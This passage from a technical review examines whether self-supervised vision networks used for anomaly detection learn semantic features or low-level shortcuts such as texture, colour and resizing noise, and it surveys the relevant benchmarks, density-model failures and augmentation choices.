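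With these remedies, a detector that started from the learned features reached a mean average precision of about 46% on a standard set of photographs, compared with 40% from random weights and 54% after training with ImageNet labels. But the task does not seem to depend on objects in particular. The network predicted the correct position for 38.4% of patch pairs overall and 39.2% of pairs taken from inside a single object. If recognising objects were the main way to solve the task, accuracy within objects should be clearly higher than overall, as it was for cars (45.6%).

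### Plausible up close, wrong as a whole

Doersch and colleagues removed a cue after finding it. *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (Jenni, Jin and Favaro, 2020) proposes a criterion for choosing tasks that don't offer such cues. An ideal transformation leaves every small patch looking like part of an ordinary photograph, but makes the whole image one that could not be an ordinary photograph. A network then can't detect the change by inspecting patches separately and has to compare distant parts of the image.

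They designed a transformation called limited context inpainting to meet this criterion. A program picks a square at a random position, keeps a border 2 to 4 pixels wide and replaces the inside with noise. A second network, the inpainter, fills in the square using only that border. It trains against a third network that learns to distinguish filled squares from real ones, so it learns to produce convincing texture that blends in at the edges. Because the inpainter has no access to the rest of the picture, it might put realistic fur where a dog's head should be. The main network learns to recognise images altered in this way.

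Larger squares produced better features, as the criterion predicts. On 64-pixel crops, probe accuracy was 61.2% with 32-pixel squares and 76.2% with 48-pixel squares. A small filled square often leaves the overall picture unchanged, so the network can only look for local flaws.

Even this task had a shortcut, because the main network could learn to detect the faint processing traces that the inpainter leaves. Jenni and colleagues therefore also passed a square from each of half the unaltered images through the inpainter, with the original contents visible, so that traces alone no longer showed which images had changed. Without this precaution, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.5%.

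The full method also uses the three rotations and a smooth warping of the whole image. The table shows how well linear probes predict object categories and facial attributes from the fifth layer of an AlexNet. The face photographs come from CelebA.

| Training task | STL-10 objects, accuracy | CelebA faces, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 47.9 | 63.2 |
| Warping | 55.3 | 64.3 |
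| Rotation | 70.1 | 62.1 |
| Limited context inpainting | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| All of these tasks | 73.7 | 69.2 |

Rotation prediction is the best single training task for objects, but for faces its features are slightly worse than those from random weights. Eyes and mouths nearly always have the same orientation across the unrotated face photographs, so a network can identify the rotation from one eye or the mouth without using the rest of the face.

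However, an eye is hardly a low-level cue in the way a colour fringe is. A network that recognises eyes has learned something about faces, but every face has eyes, so this doesn't help it tell one face from another. The criterion rules out local cues, which may or may not be low-level, but it does not guarantee that global cues are semantic. For example, a network could detect that a filled square doesn't match the lighting elsewhere in the picture.

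Jenni and colleagues also tested sensitivity to global structure more directly. They cut photographs into a grid of 16 tiles, shuffled the tiles and had a network paint over the seams. This kept the local texture but scrambled the scene. A linear classifier then had to tell real photographs from scrambled ones. It was right 85% of the time with their features and 78% with features from a network trained on ImageNet labels. They concluded that a network could mostly solve ImageNet classification using local statistics.

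The comparison is not quite fair to the labelled network. Jenni and colleagues had trained their network to detect painted-in regions, and the seams of the scrambled images were painted in by a similar method, although the network had not been trained on scrambled images. Some of its 7-point advantage may come from this training. On the ordinary ImageNet probe, its fifth-layer features reached 41.4%, compared with 36.5% for rotation alone and 50.5% for labels, so choosing tasks by the criterion closed about a third of the gap between rotation and labels.

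### The lowest loss without the shape

A network trained by contrastive learning can still solve its task with an easy cue, even though it does not have to identify any transformation. For example, a dataset might consist of pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture has a hue, drawn uniformly from the colour wheel, and a shape, drawn independently from a series that morphs from a disc to a star to a square and back to a disc. The augmentations change neither hue nor shape. The network maps each picture to a point on a circle.

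Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, analysed the loss for an unlimited number of other images. Leaving out constants, it is

L = (1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)·f(x⁻)/τ),

where x and x⁺ are two copies of one picture, x⁻ is a copy of another, E is an average and τ is the temperature. The first term is zero when both copies land on the same point. The second is smallest when the points are spread evenly around the circle.

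A network that outputs only the hue's position on the colour wheel reaches the lowest possible loss, although it can't tell a star from a square. Both copies of a picture have the same hue, so the first term is zero. The hues are evenly spread, so the second term is as small as it can be. A network that outputs only the shape's position in the series reaches the same loss. Robinson and colleagues proved this for any number of independent features and for spheres of any dimension, provided that each feature is spread evenly over the sphere.

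That condition is restrictive. At a temperature of 0.5, the smallest possible value of the second term is 0.82 on a circle, but 0.60 if the network can use an ordinary sphere instead. A network that arranged the pictures by hue around the sphere's equator would still be at 0.82, and it could lower its loss by also using the shape to spread them towards the poles. Real networks usually have a hundred or more output dimensions, and few simple features could fill a space that large. So the theorem shows that a network can reach a low loss without learning the shape, but not that training will produce such a network.

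Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks with different settings on images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Networks that did better at the training task, as measured by a lower loss, tended to encode colour better but shape and texture worse. In seven networks trained on photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, a lower loss also went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the photographed objects.

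Making the comparisons harder can change what a network learns. A lower temperature gives more weight to the other images that most resemble the current one. If those images have the same colour, colour no longer helps and the network has to rely on other features. Networks trained with a lower temperature encoded shape and texture better but colour worse, and choosing more similar images for comparison had the same effect. Robinson and colleagues proved that in the extreme case, where all the images in a comparison share a feature, any network with the lowest loss discards that feature.

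Their remedy, implicit feature modification, tries to avoid this trade. It makes the two copies of a picture look less alike to the loss, and the other pictures more alike, by a small amount ε:

L_ε = −log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σₖ exp((sₖ + ε)/τ) ) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two copies and sₖ the similarity to another picture. In the earlier example of two dog crops and one other photograph, the matching crop had a share of 83%. With ε set to 0.1, that share drops to 77%, so the features that the network already uses are no longer quite enough. Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one, which means that the network still has a reason to keep the old features.

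On the artificial images, this improved how well the features captured colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On a set of 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On medical images of lungs, the share of variance the features explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 57% to 62%. At the same setting, though, accuracy within one grade on one of the disease ratings fell from 81.8% to 80.6%, so the method reduces the harm to other features but does not always remove it.

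### When an easy feature crowds out a harder one

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built datasets that let them control how strongly two features compete. In one, each image contained two handwritten digits, the first always 20 pixels wide and the second between 20 and 80. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recognised the first digit.

| Width of the other digit | Labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Random weights |
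|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

When an image contains two digits of the same size, SimCLR learns features for both. When one digit is four times as wide as the other, the features still make the large digit easy to identify, but for the small one they are hardly better than those of an untrained network. A lower temperature delays this loss but doesn't prevent it. The number of objects alone doesn't explain the problem, because SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with eight digits of equal size.

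In another dataset, Chen and colleagues laid copies of a digit over each ImageNet photograph. The more distinct digits they used, the better SimCLR's features became for recognising digits and the worse for recognising the photographed objects. Changing the batch size made almost no difference.

In the most extreme test, researchers added a few channels of random bits to each image and kept those bits identical in both augmented copies. Twenty bits allow about a million patterns, so in a batch of 1,024 images, a given image has about a 0.1% chance of sharing its pattern with another. A network can therefore match nearly every pair using only the bits. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning useful features, while a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the image, was much less affected.

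A photograph's own colours can provide the same kind of shortcut as artificially added random bits. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that accuracy fell from 67.9% to 45.7% without colour augmentation. This augmentation removes a shortcut that someone had already identified, and it works only when that shortcut is useless for the task. If the task involves both the digit and the photograph behind it, no augmentation can remove one without harming the other.

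Li, Fan and colleagues also offered an explanation of why training may not correct itself. If a network with 100 output numbers has reached the lowest loss possible for its size but has discarded some information, adding 100 zeros to each output vector leaves the similarities between vectors, and therefore the loss, unchanged. They proved that the resulting 200-number network is at either a local minimum or a saddle point of its loss, so small training steps may not lead away from it. Leaving would also reduce the loss only slightly, because at a temperature of 0.5 the lowest value of the second term in the loss above is about 0.02 for 100 output numbers and 0.01 for 200. The argument is incomplete, because training can usually escape from a saddle point and the proof does not establish which of the two it is.

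Their remedy is to train the network to fill in missing patches as well. If the network ignores the digit, it can't restore the pixels of the digit, and the error shows up in the loss. They tested this on digits placed over photographs of ten kinds of object:

| Training | Digit | Background object |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9 | 47.3 |
| BYOL (a related method without other images) | 15.5 | 49.0 |
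| Contrastive + filling in patches | 88.3 | 46.5 |
| Digit labels only | 96.1 | 11.4 |
| Background labels only | 12.9 | 56.7 |
| Both kinds of label | 93.0 | 54.5 |

Filling in patches raises the digit score by more than 70 points and lowers the background score by at most 2.5 points. But on its own, filling in patches produced features that reached only 43.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.0% for the combination. Rebuilding pixels makes a network retain information, but a linear classifier may find that information hard to use.

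In these datasets, the easy feature isn't always the low-level one. Here the networks learned the photographed object and ignored the digit, whereas in tests by Chen and colleagues, they learned the digits at the expense of the objects. Which feature they learn depends on how large and varied each one is. On ordinary photographs, Chen and colleagues found that SimCLR's features grouped the regions of a dog's head into parts of the face, much like features trained with labels, while raw pixels did not. This finding comes from a few example pictures, but it is evidence that networks don't always learn the shortcut.

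### An elephant-skinned knife

To test which feature wins on photographs, researchers use images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. Robert Geirhos and others introduced the standard collection, making each image by combining the outlines of one photograph with the textures of another. The shape bias of a network is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

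where N_shape counts the images that the network classifies by shape and N_texture those it classifies by texture. Images that it classifies as anything else don't count. People mostly go by shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 on each of several tasks. They then froze each network's features and trained a classifier on them with ImageNet labels, so that every network could classify objects. All figures are percentages.

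| Training | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 13.5 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Exemplar (an earlier task of matching altered copies) | 7.5 | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| Rotation | 14.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 |
| Labels, with SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1 | 34.0 | 40.4 |

All five networks classify images by texture more often than by shape. The rotation and SimCLR networks have a higher shape bias than the network trained ordinarily with labels. But the rotation network's shape bias is higher mainly because it recognised far fewer textures, as it named the shape only 0.7 points more often than the labelled network. Training with labels and SimCLR's augmentations produced a higher shape bias than SimCLR itself. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the augmentations probably mattered more than the training objective.

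Cropping encourages the use of texture. A small crop may cut off most of an animal's outline but still contain plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues trained a network with labels on central crops instead of random ones, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With colour changes, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training, they raised it to 62.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. But contrastive detectors such as CSI failed almost completely without cropping, which blocks another shortcut even though it encourages the use of texture. Consistent with this, *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) found that self-supervised networks generally had a higher shape bias than one trained with labels, except for SwAV, which uses many crops of each image.

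A wider comparison found less difference between supervised and self-supervised training. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, tested eight contrastive networks and 24 supervised ones. Most of the contrastive networks relied strongly on texture. Three versions of SimCLR did so less, choosing texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of cases, but one supervised network fell in the same range, at 60.7%. Contrastive and supervised networks also agreed on which images they got wrong as much as networks of the same kind did, and much more than either agreed with people. This suggests that they relied on similar cues.

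These tests measure what information a classifier uses, but the features may contain more. Hermann and colleagues trained a probe to identify shape from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained with labels, and it was right 66.2% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. The same network rarely classified images by shape. The classifiers on top of the self-supervised networks had also learned from ImageNet labels, so the labels may explain part of their bias towards texture. An anomaly detector has no such classifier, and its score could weigh shape and texture differently.

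The test images themselves may be unreliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed people images from the standard collection and found that they often disagreed about the texture. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement. When ImageNet-trained networks could choose from all 1,000 categories, they named the shape in the same images only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. The test usually allows only a few categories, so a network has to pick one of them even when its first choice was something else.

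Kim and colleagues also object to measuring shape bias as a ratio, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The rotation network in the table above is a mild case of this. Their replacement test shows shape and texture in separate images, using categories that people can recognise by that feature alone, and scores each by how high the right answer ranks among all categories. Agreement between people rises to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and the networks recognise 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Both percentages are much higher than on the old images, but texture still leads by 17 points, as before.

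Another way to avoid the ratio is to keep the pieces of an image and change only their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses 72 pairs of such images, all showing animals. For a human baseline, people saw each image for three quarters of a second and chose from nine animals. As the title indicates, vision models differ in how well they use the whole shape, and earlier tests had missed this. These pairs suit the dispute over self-supervision better than an image of an elephant-skinned knife, because a network that only registers which textures are present has little information for telling the two images in a pair apart.

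The idea that training images matter more than the objective has also held up. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares networks trained on three image collections with and without a regime modelled on how human vision develops, and reports that the regime makes networks rely on shape. If so, training on photographs does not inevitably produce a strong preference for texture.

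### Labels have shortcuts too

Training with labels can also reward low-level cues, so the colour fringes and the random bits don't show that self-supervised training is the less semantic method. In Hermann and colleagues' comparison, the network trained with labels relied on texture more than the rotation and SimCLR networks did. A label such as "leopard" doesn't specify whether the network should recognise the animal or only its spots.

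Some of the comparisons that favour labels are also uneven. When Chen and colleagues laid digits over photographs, the network trained with labels kept its accuracy on ImageNet objects, but its labels named those objects, so its training favoured ignoring the digits. SimCLR's training included no information about which feature would be tested.

Li, Fan and colleagues found that training on labels preserved only the labelled feature. The network trained on background labels recognised 12.9% of the digits, and the one trained on digit labels recognised 11.4% of the backgrounds, where guessing gets 10%. The same happened with photographs of faces. Features from a network trained on ethnicity labels gave 76.8% accuracy for gender, slightly below SimCLR's 78.1%, while those from a network trained on gender labels gave 92.5%.

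Labels do help when the important features are known in advance. Training with both kinds of label gave 93.0% on digits and 54.5% on backgrounds, better than any contrastive method on its own. But in anomaly detection, the important feature may be one that nobody has labelled. If a detector has to notice an unfamiliar digit in front of familiar backgrounds, a network trained to name the backgrounds would be no better prepared than SimCLR. The network that also learned to fill in missing patches, without any labels, would be far better prepared than either.

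## Do the usual benchmarks test for semantic content?

A high AUROC is good evidence that a detector recognises objects only if simpler cues, such as colour or texture, could not have separated the normal images from the anomalies. Whether they could depends largely on where the anomalies come from. Researchers use three main designs:

| Design | Example | What may differ besides the kind of object |
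|---|---|---|
| One dataset against another | CIFAR-10 photographs normal, house numbers anomalous | Cameras, cropping, resizing, compression, smoothness |
| One class against the rest | Aeroplanes normal, the other nine CIFAR-10 classes anomalous | Typical colours and backgrounds, such as sky or grass |
| One class held out | Nine CIFAR-10 classes normal, cats anomalous | Backgrounds and poses peculiar to the held-out class |

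### Telling two datasets apart

Ahmed and Courville object most strongly to benchmarks that take normal images from one dataset and anomalies from another. Datasets differ in cameras and compression, and these benchmarks reward a detector for flagging such differences, which a system in use should tolerate. Some dataset pairs also share categories. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which is often used as its source of anomalies, both contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds. A detector that recognised a Tiny ImageNet frog as a frog and passed it as normal would be scored as wrong.

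To show how easy these tests can be, they built a detector with no neural network. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10, then scores a new image by how likely its pixels are under those curves. It ignores how neighbouring pixels fit together, so it can't represent even an edge. The table gives its average precision in per cent. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene images.

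| Anomalies | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0 |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8 |
| iSUN | 99.2 |

On four of the five sets, this is about as good as the neural detectors of the time, but the same detector did hardly better than chance on held-out CIFAR-10 classes. The fifth set, cropped LSUN, consists mostly of patches with uniform colour and texture. These are also easy to detect by measuring how much edge each image contains, which gives an average precision of about 87.5%.

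Resized images turned out to have a flaw of their own. Tack and colleagues noticed that the widely used resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. To measure how much this gives away, they scored images by roughness alone. The total variation of an image x adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

and the anomaly score is the distance between TV(x) and its average over the training images. They then made new versions of both test sets with a correct resizing operation. The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained on CIFAR-10.

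| Detector | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness alone | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rotation | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Rotation and shifts | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

On the faulty LSUN images, a detector that uses only roughness beats rotation prediction by more than six points. Correcting the images lowers the rotation detector's score by 11.5 points on LSUN and 7.3 on ImageNet, but lowers the score of the classifier trained with labels by only 3.2 and 0.9. On ImageNet, the rotation detector appeared to be better before the correction, but the classifier leads by four points afterwards.

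Some of the drop may come from a change in the photographs rather than the noise, because the corrected sets contain different images. The corrected ImageNet set, for example, draws on fewer than 30 categories, compared with 200 in the faulty one. The self-supervised detectors also stay well above 50% on the corrected images, where roughness doesn't help, so they rely on more than roughness.

### Inside a single dataset

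Testing one class against the rest removes most of these differences, since all the images come from the same collection. Most of the AUROCs for self-supervised detectors in the earlier sections come from this design. Its weakness is that the normal class has typical surroundings. Aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, so when they are the normal class, a detector can reject many cars and trucks because of the ground beneath them.

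Simple methods do surprisingly well on some classes. In figures that Tack and colleagues quote, a one-class support vector machine without a neural network reaches 75.2% with deer as the normal class and 71.8% with frogs, though only 48.5% with trucks. The rotation detector of Hendrycks and colleagues originally scored 77.2% on deer, only two points higher, but reached 89.4% when re-run with another architecture. Backgrounds can also hide anomalies because, as Ruff and colleagues point out, they can make pictures of completely different objects similar pixel by pixel.

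Ahmed and Courville discourage this design for another reason. Someone who trains a detector on one kind of object usually wants to find subtle variations of it, such as a damaged part, but the other nine CIFAR-10 classes are mostly nothing like the normal one.

Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class and treating all the others as normal. The normal images then already include sky, water, grass and roads, so an unusual background colour seldom marks the new class. That probably explains why their pixel model failed here. But the setting can still give some classes away. Ringneck snakes are small, so people often photograph them in a hand, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. Ahmed and Courville therefore advise holding out each class in turn, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice.

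Their own results suggest that these two giveaways mattered little. A classifier trained only on labels had an average precision of 22.5% for race cars, compared with 21.5% for all car types, and 20.2% for ringneck snakes, compared with 18.6% for all snakes. Both differences are within the spread between runs. But a classifier's confidence may be a poor way to exploit such cues, and a different detector might use them more.

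### When house numbers look more normal than the training data

The best-known failure on a dataset pair involves Glow, a generative model that learns to assign a probability density to every possible image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own photographs. Using density to detect anomalies requires the reverse, since an image unlike the training data should get a low density.

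The results are in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x)/D, where D is the number of values in the image (here 3,072), so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over a whole image the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical image of a house number gets a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. But a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers. It scored 2.057 bits on new house numbers, only a third of a bit better than the Glow trained without them. House numbers seem easy to model whatever the training data.

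One explanation is that their pixel values vary less. Suppose a model describes each pixel by a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For pixels whose average squared value is v, the average log density is

−½ log(2πσ²) − v/(2σ²).

The training pixels have v = σ², so the last term is −1/2. Anomalous pixels with the same mean but half the standard deviation have v = σ²/4, which makes the term −1/8. Their average log-likelihood is therefore higher by 0.375 nats, or 0.54 bits, per dimension, only because their values are closer to the mean. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a more general version of this result for a simplified form of Glow.

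An input with high density is not necessarily typical. A plain grey picture might have the highest density under a model of photographs, yet people rarely take such pictures. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a test that flags inputs whose likelihoods are unusual for the training data, including unusually high ones. The test worked in several of the difficult cases.

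Others blame the background, because a log-likelihood adds up contributions from the whole image, so a plain wall can outweigh the unfamiliar object in front of it. According to *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021), Ren and colleagues showed that likelihoods can reveal unfamiliar images once the score accounts for background statistics. For PixelCNN++, another generative model, their likelihood ratio raised the AUROC on house numbers from 8.3% to 91.2%.

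Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. In one experiment, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes, they started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, making the image simpler at each step. They measure complexity by the size of the compressed image file, and correct the anomaly score as follows:

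S(x) = −ℓ(x) − L(x).

Here ℓ(x) is the log-likelihood and L(x) is the size of the compressed file, both in bits per dimension. The score compares the model with a general-purpose compressor. Suppose the compressor needs 6 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 4 for a house number. Using Glow's average values, the photograph scores 3.46 − 6 = −2.54 and the house number scores 2.39 − 4 = −1.61, so the house number is now more anomalous.

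*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, newer generators that learn to remove noise from images.

Tack and colleagues list results for many of these methods, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 8.3 | 58.2 |
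| Glow, corrected for complexity | 95.0 | 73.6 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood | 8.3 | 52.6 |
| PixelCNN++, corrected for complexity | 92.9 | 53.5 |
| Roughness alone | 85.9 | 52.1 |
| Rotation | 97.6 | 79.0 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 89.2 |

The gap between 8.3% for Glow and 97.6% for rotation prediction isn't strong evidence that predicting rotations teaches a network about objects, because a detector can distinguish house numbers from photographs without semantic features. Glow's AUROC of 8.3% is far from chance. Its likelihood separates the two sets well but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing the score would give 91.7%. Correcting for file size gives 95.0%, and roughness alone gives 85.9%. The gap does show that the rotation score doesn't misrank simple images the way the likelihood does.

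CIFAR-100 is a better comparison because roughness is almost useless there. Rotation prediction leads Glow by 20.8 points, but correcting Glow for complexity reduces the lead to 5.4. CSI leads the corrected Glow by 15.6 points, which is harder to explain by simplicity, although colours and finer textures could still account for some of the gap.

A better density model would not necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how one records the data. If f is an invertible change of representation, then

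p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|.

Suppose the data are squares whose side lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every square has a density of 1 when recorded by side length, but when recorded by area, a square with side 0.1 has a density of 5 and a square with side 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The large squares now look unusual, though the squares themselves haven't changed. Under weak assumptions, there is even a representation in which every point has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any point from the others.

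A detector therefore needs some assumption about which differences matter. In self-supervised detectors, much of it comes from the pretext task and the augmentations.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Researchers can also take that assumption from the test, by choosing augmentations that suit its anomalies. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, argue that this accounts for much of the reported success of self-supervised detectors. They ran 420 detection tasks. In 60, they made the anomalies by masking a patch of a normal image, flipping the image or inverting its colours. The other 360 pair one class with another from the same dataset, using datasets of digits, clothing and house numbers, as well as CIFAR-10.

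They compared three kinds of detector. The first, like Golan and El-Yaniv's, predicts which alteration a program has applied to an image. The second is a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore the original image from an altered copy, and its error is the anomaly score. The third, DeepSAD, learns to place the features of normal images near a centre and those of altered copies far from it. The table gives the first detector's AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

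| Alteration used in training | Masked patch | Flipped | Colours inverted | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked patch | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Inverted colours | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
| Golan and El-Yaniv's set | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

Training on the same alteration gives the best result for each kind of artificial anomaly, and the other two detectors show the same pattern. The amount of alteration also matters. When the anomalies' masked patches averaged 19% of the image's width, training the autoencoder on patches of up to 40% helped, but patches of 60% or more made detection worse than training on unaltered images.

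The last column is the most relevant to the dispute. A network that learns only to spot inverted colours separates CIFAR-10 classes with an AUROC of 75.3%, less than three points behind one that learns to spot flips. Recognising an inverted picture mainly requires knowing which colours are usual, such as blue for the sky. A network can therefore score in the seventies on this benchmark by learning a task that hardly depends on shape. Golan and El-Yaniv's set adds another 8 to 11 points, which may be harder to explain by colour.

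The clearest example of a match comes from images of house numbers, with 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the anomaly. A denoising autoencoder trained to turn rotated 6s upright also tends to turn a 9 into a 6, and the large reconstruction error identifies the 9 as an anomaly. Its AUROC is 90.3%, compared with 54.9% for an ordinary autoencoder. Rotation works here because a 9 looks like an upside-down 6, but it would be a less obvious choice for detecting a 7.

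An average can also hide that an augmentation makes some anomalies easier to detect and others harder. With aeroplanes as the normal class, rotation improved DeepSAD's average over the other nine classes but made it worse at detecting cars and trucks. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the detector could already identify cars and trucks by the ground in the pictures, and that training on rotated aeroplanes taught it to find anomalies with sky in them, such as birds.

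Across the 360 pairs of real classes, five of the 13 augmentations made DeepSAD significantly worse than its counterpart without augmentations, while five others, including rotation and flips, made it significantly better. A researcher who reports only the best of many augmentations is therefore using the test labels as hidden supervision.

The argument is strongest for the artificial anomalies, where Yoo and colleagues knew exactly how well the augmentation matched the anomalies. For real classes, they have no separate measure of the match. It is close to circular to infer that rotation resembles the difference between dogs and cats because it helps detect that difference. Rotation might equally help because it forces the network to learn about the parts of a dog. Hidden supervision is therefore a good reason to distrust comparisons between detectors, but weaker evidence that their features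 are low-level.

One response is to choose the augmentation without labels. Yoo, in *DSV*, proposed a measure for comparing detectors in this way and found that it outperformed a range of alternatives on 21 tasks. Its drawback is that someone has to train every candidate first. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, instead adjust the augmentation during training. Their method needs a second set of images that contains both normal examples and anomalies, without labels to say which is which. It alternates between two steps:

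1. Train the network to separate normal images from altered copies.
2. Change the alteration, for instance the angle of rotation, so that the normal images and altered copies together resemble the unlabelled set more closely.

The second step lowers the loss

L = ½ Σ (‖z − μ_normal‖ + ‖z − μ_altered‖),

where z runs over the rescaled features of the unlabelled images, and the two μ are the average features of the normal images and the altered copies.

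On 18 tasks with house numbers, the method averaged 80.6%, against 71.4% for a detector that drew a new random angle in each round of training. Its highest score, 94.4%, was for finding a 9 among 6s. Results on 23 kinds of industrial defect were more mixed. It was the best method on nine, but on carpets with metal contamination its AUROC was 7.6%, meaning it nearly always ranked a contaminated carpet as more normal than a clean one.

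Self-tuning uses evidence from the anomalies instead of a researcher's guess, so it is less suited to kinds of anomaly that nobody has encountered. People also still have to make the broader choice. The researchers selected rotation for the digits and darkened patches for the defects, and the method adjusted only the details. Finding the right angle for turning a 6 into a 9 may make a detector useful, but it doesn't show that the detector has learned what digits look like in general.

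### Changing the object and its surroundings separately

A more informative benchmark would include changes that a detector should ignore. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) describes how to build one from any dataset with several labelled attributes. It chooses one attribute as a nuisance, such as the direction a car faces, and another as relevant, such as the car's model. It then removes some combinations from the training data, for example all left-facing cars of one model and all right-facing cars of another.

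The test set contains both true anomalies, such as an unknown model, and pseudo-anomalies, such as a known model facing the direction missing from its training photographs. A good detector should flag the unknown model and pass the known one, so Cohen and colleagues measure false alarms on pseudo-anomalies as well as overall accuracy. A detector that responds to any unfamiliar combination can score well on an ordinary benchmark, but it raises false alarms on this one.

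Their own detector gets labels for the nuisance attribute, but none for the relevant ones. For a collection of shoes that includes both photographs and sketches, its contrastive loss pushes photographs away from other photographs and sketches away from other sketches, but never a photograph away from a sketch. This removes one training pressure to encode the difference between photographs and sketches. Cohen and colleagues report that their method improves both measures. But it starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of labeling the nuisance attribute than about what self-supervision learns by itself.

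Two newer tests of image classifiers, *Visual Anagrams* (2025) and one by Kim and colleagues (2026), also separate shape from texture, and either could be adapted to test anomaly detection. For example, with enough anagrams, one could train a detector on arrangements of pieces that show one animal, then test whether it flags arrangements of the same pieces that show another.

In the example of dogs and a cat, a decisive test would need two sets of anomalies. The first would contain cats that match the training dogs in background, pose, coat colour, fur texture, camera, resolution, compression and file size. The second would contain dogs that differ from the training dogs in those respects. A detector that relies on semantic content should score well above 50% on the cats and close to 50% on the dogs. A detector that relies on low-level statistics should do the opposite, and one that reacts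 to any difference would score high on both.

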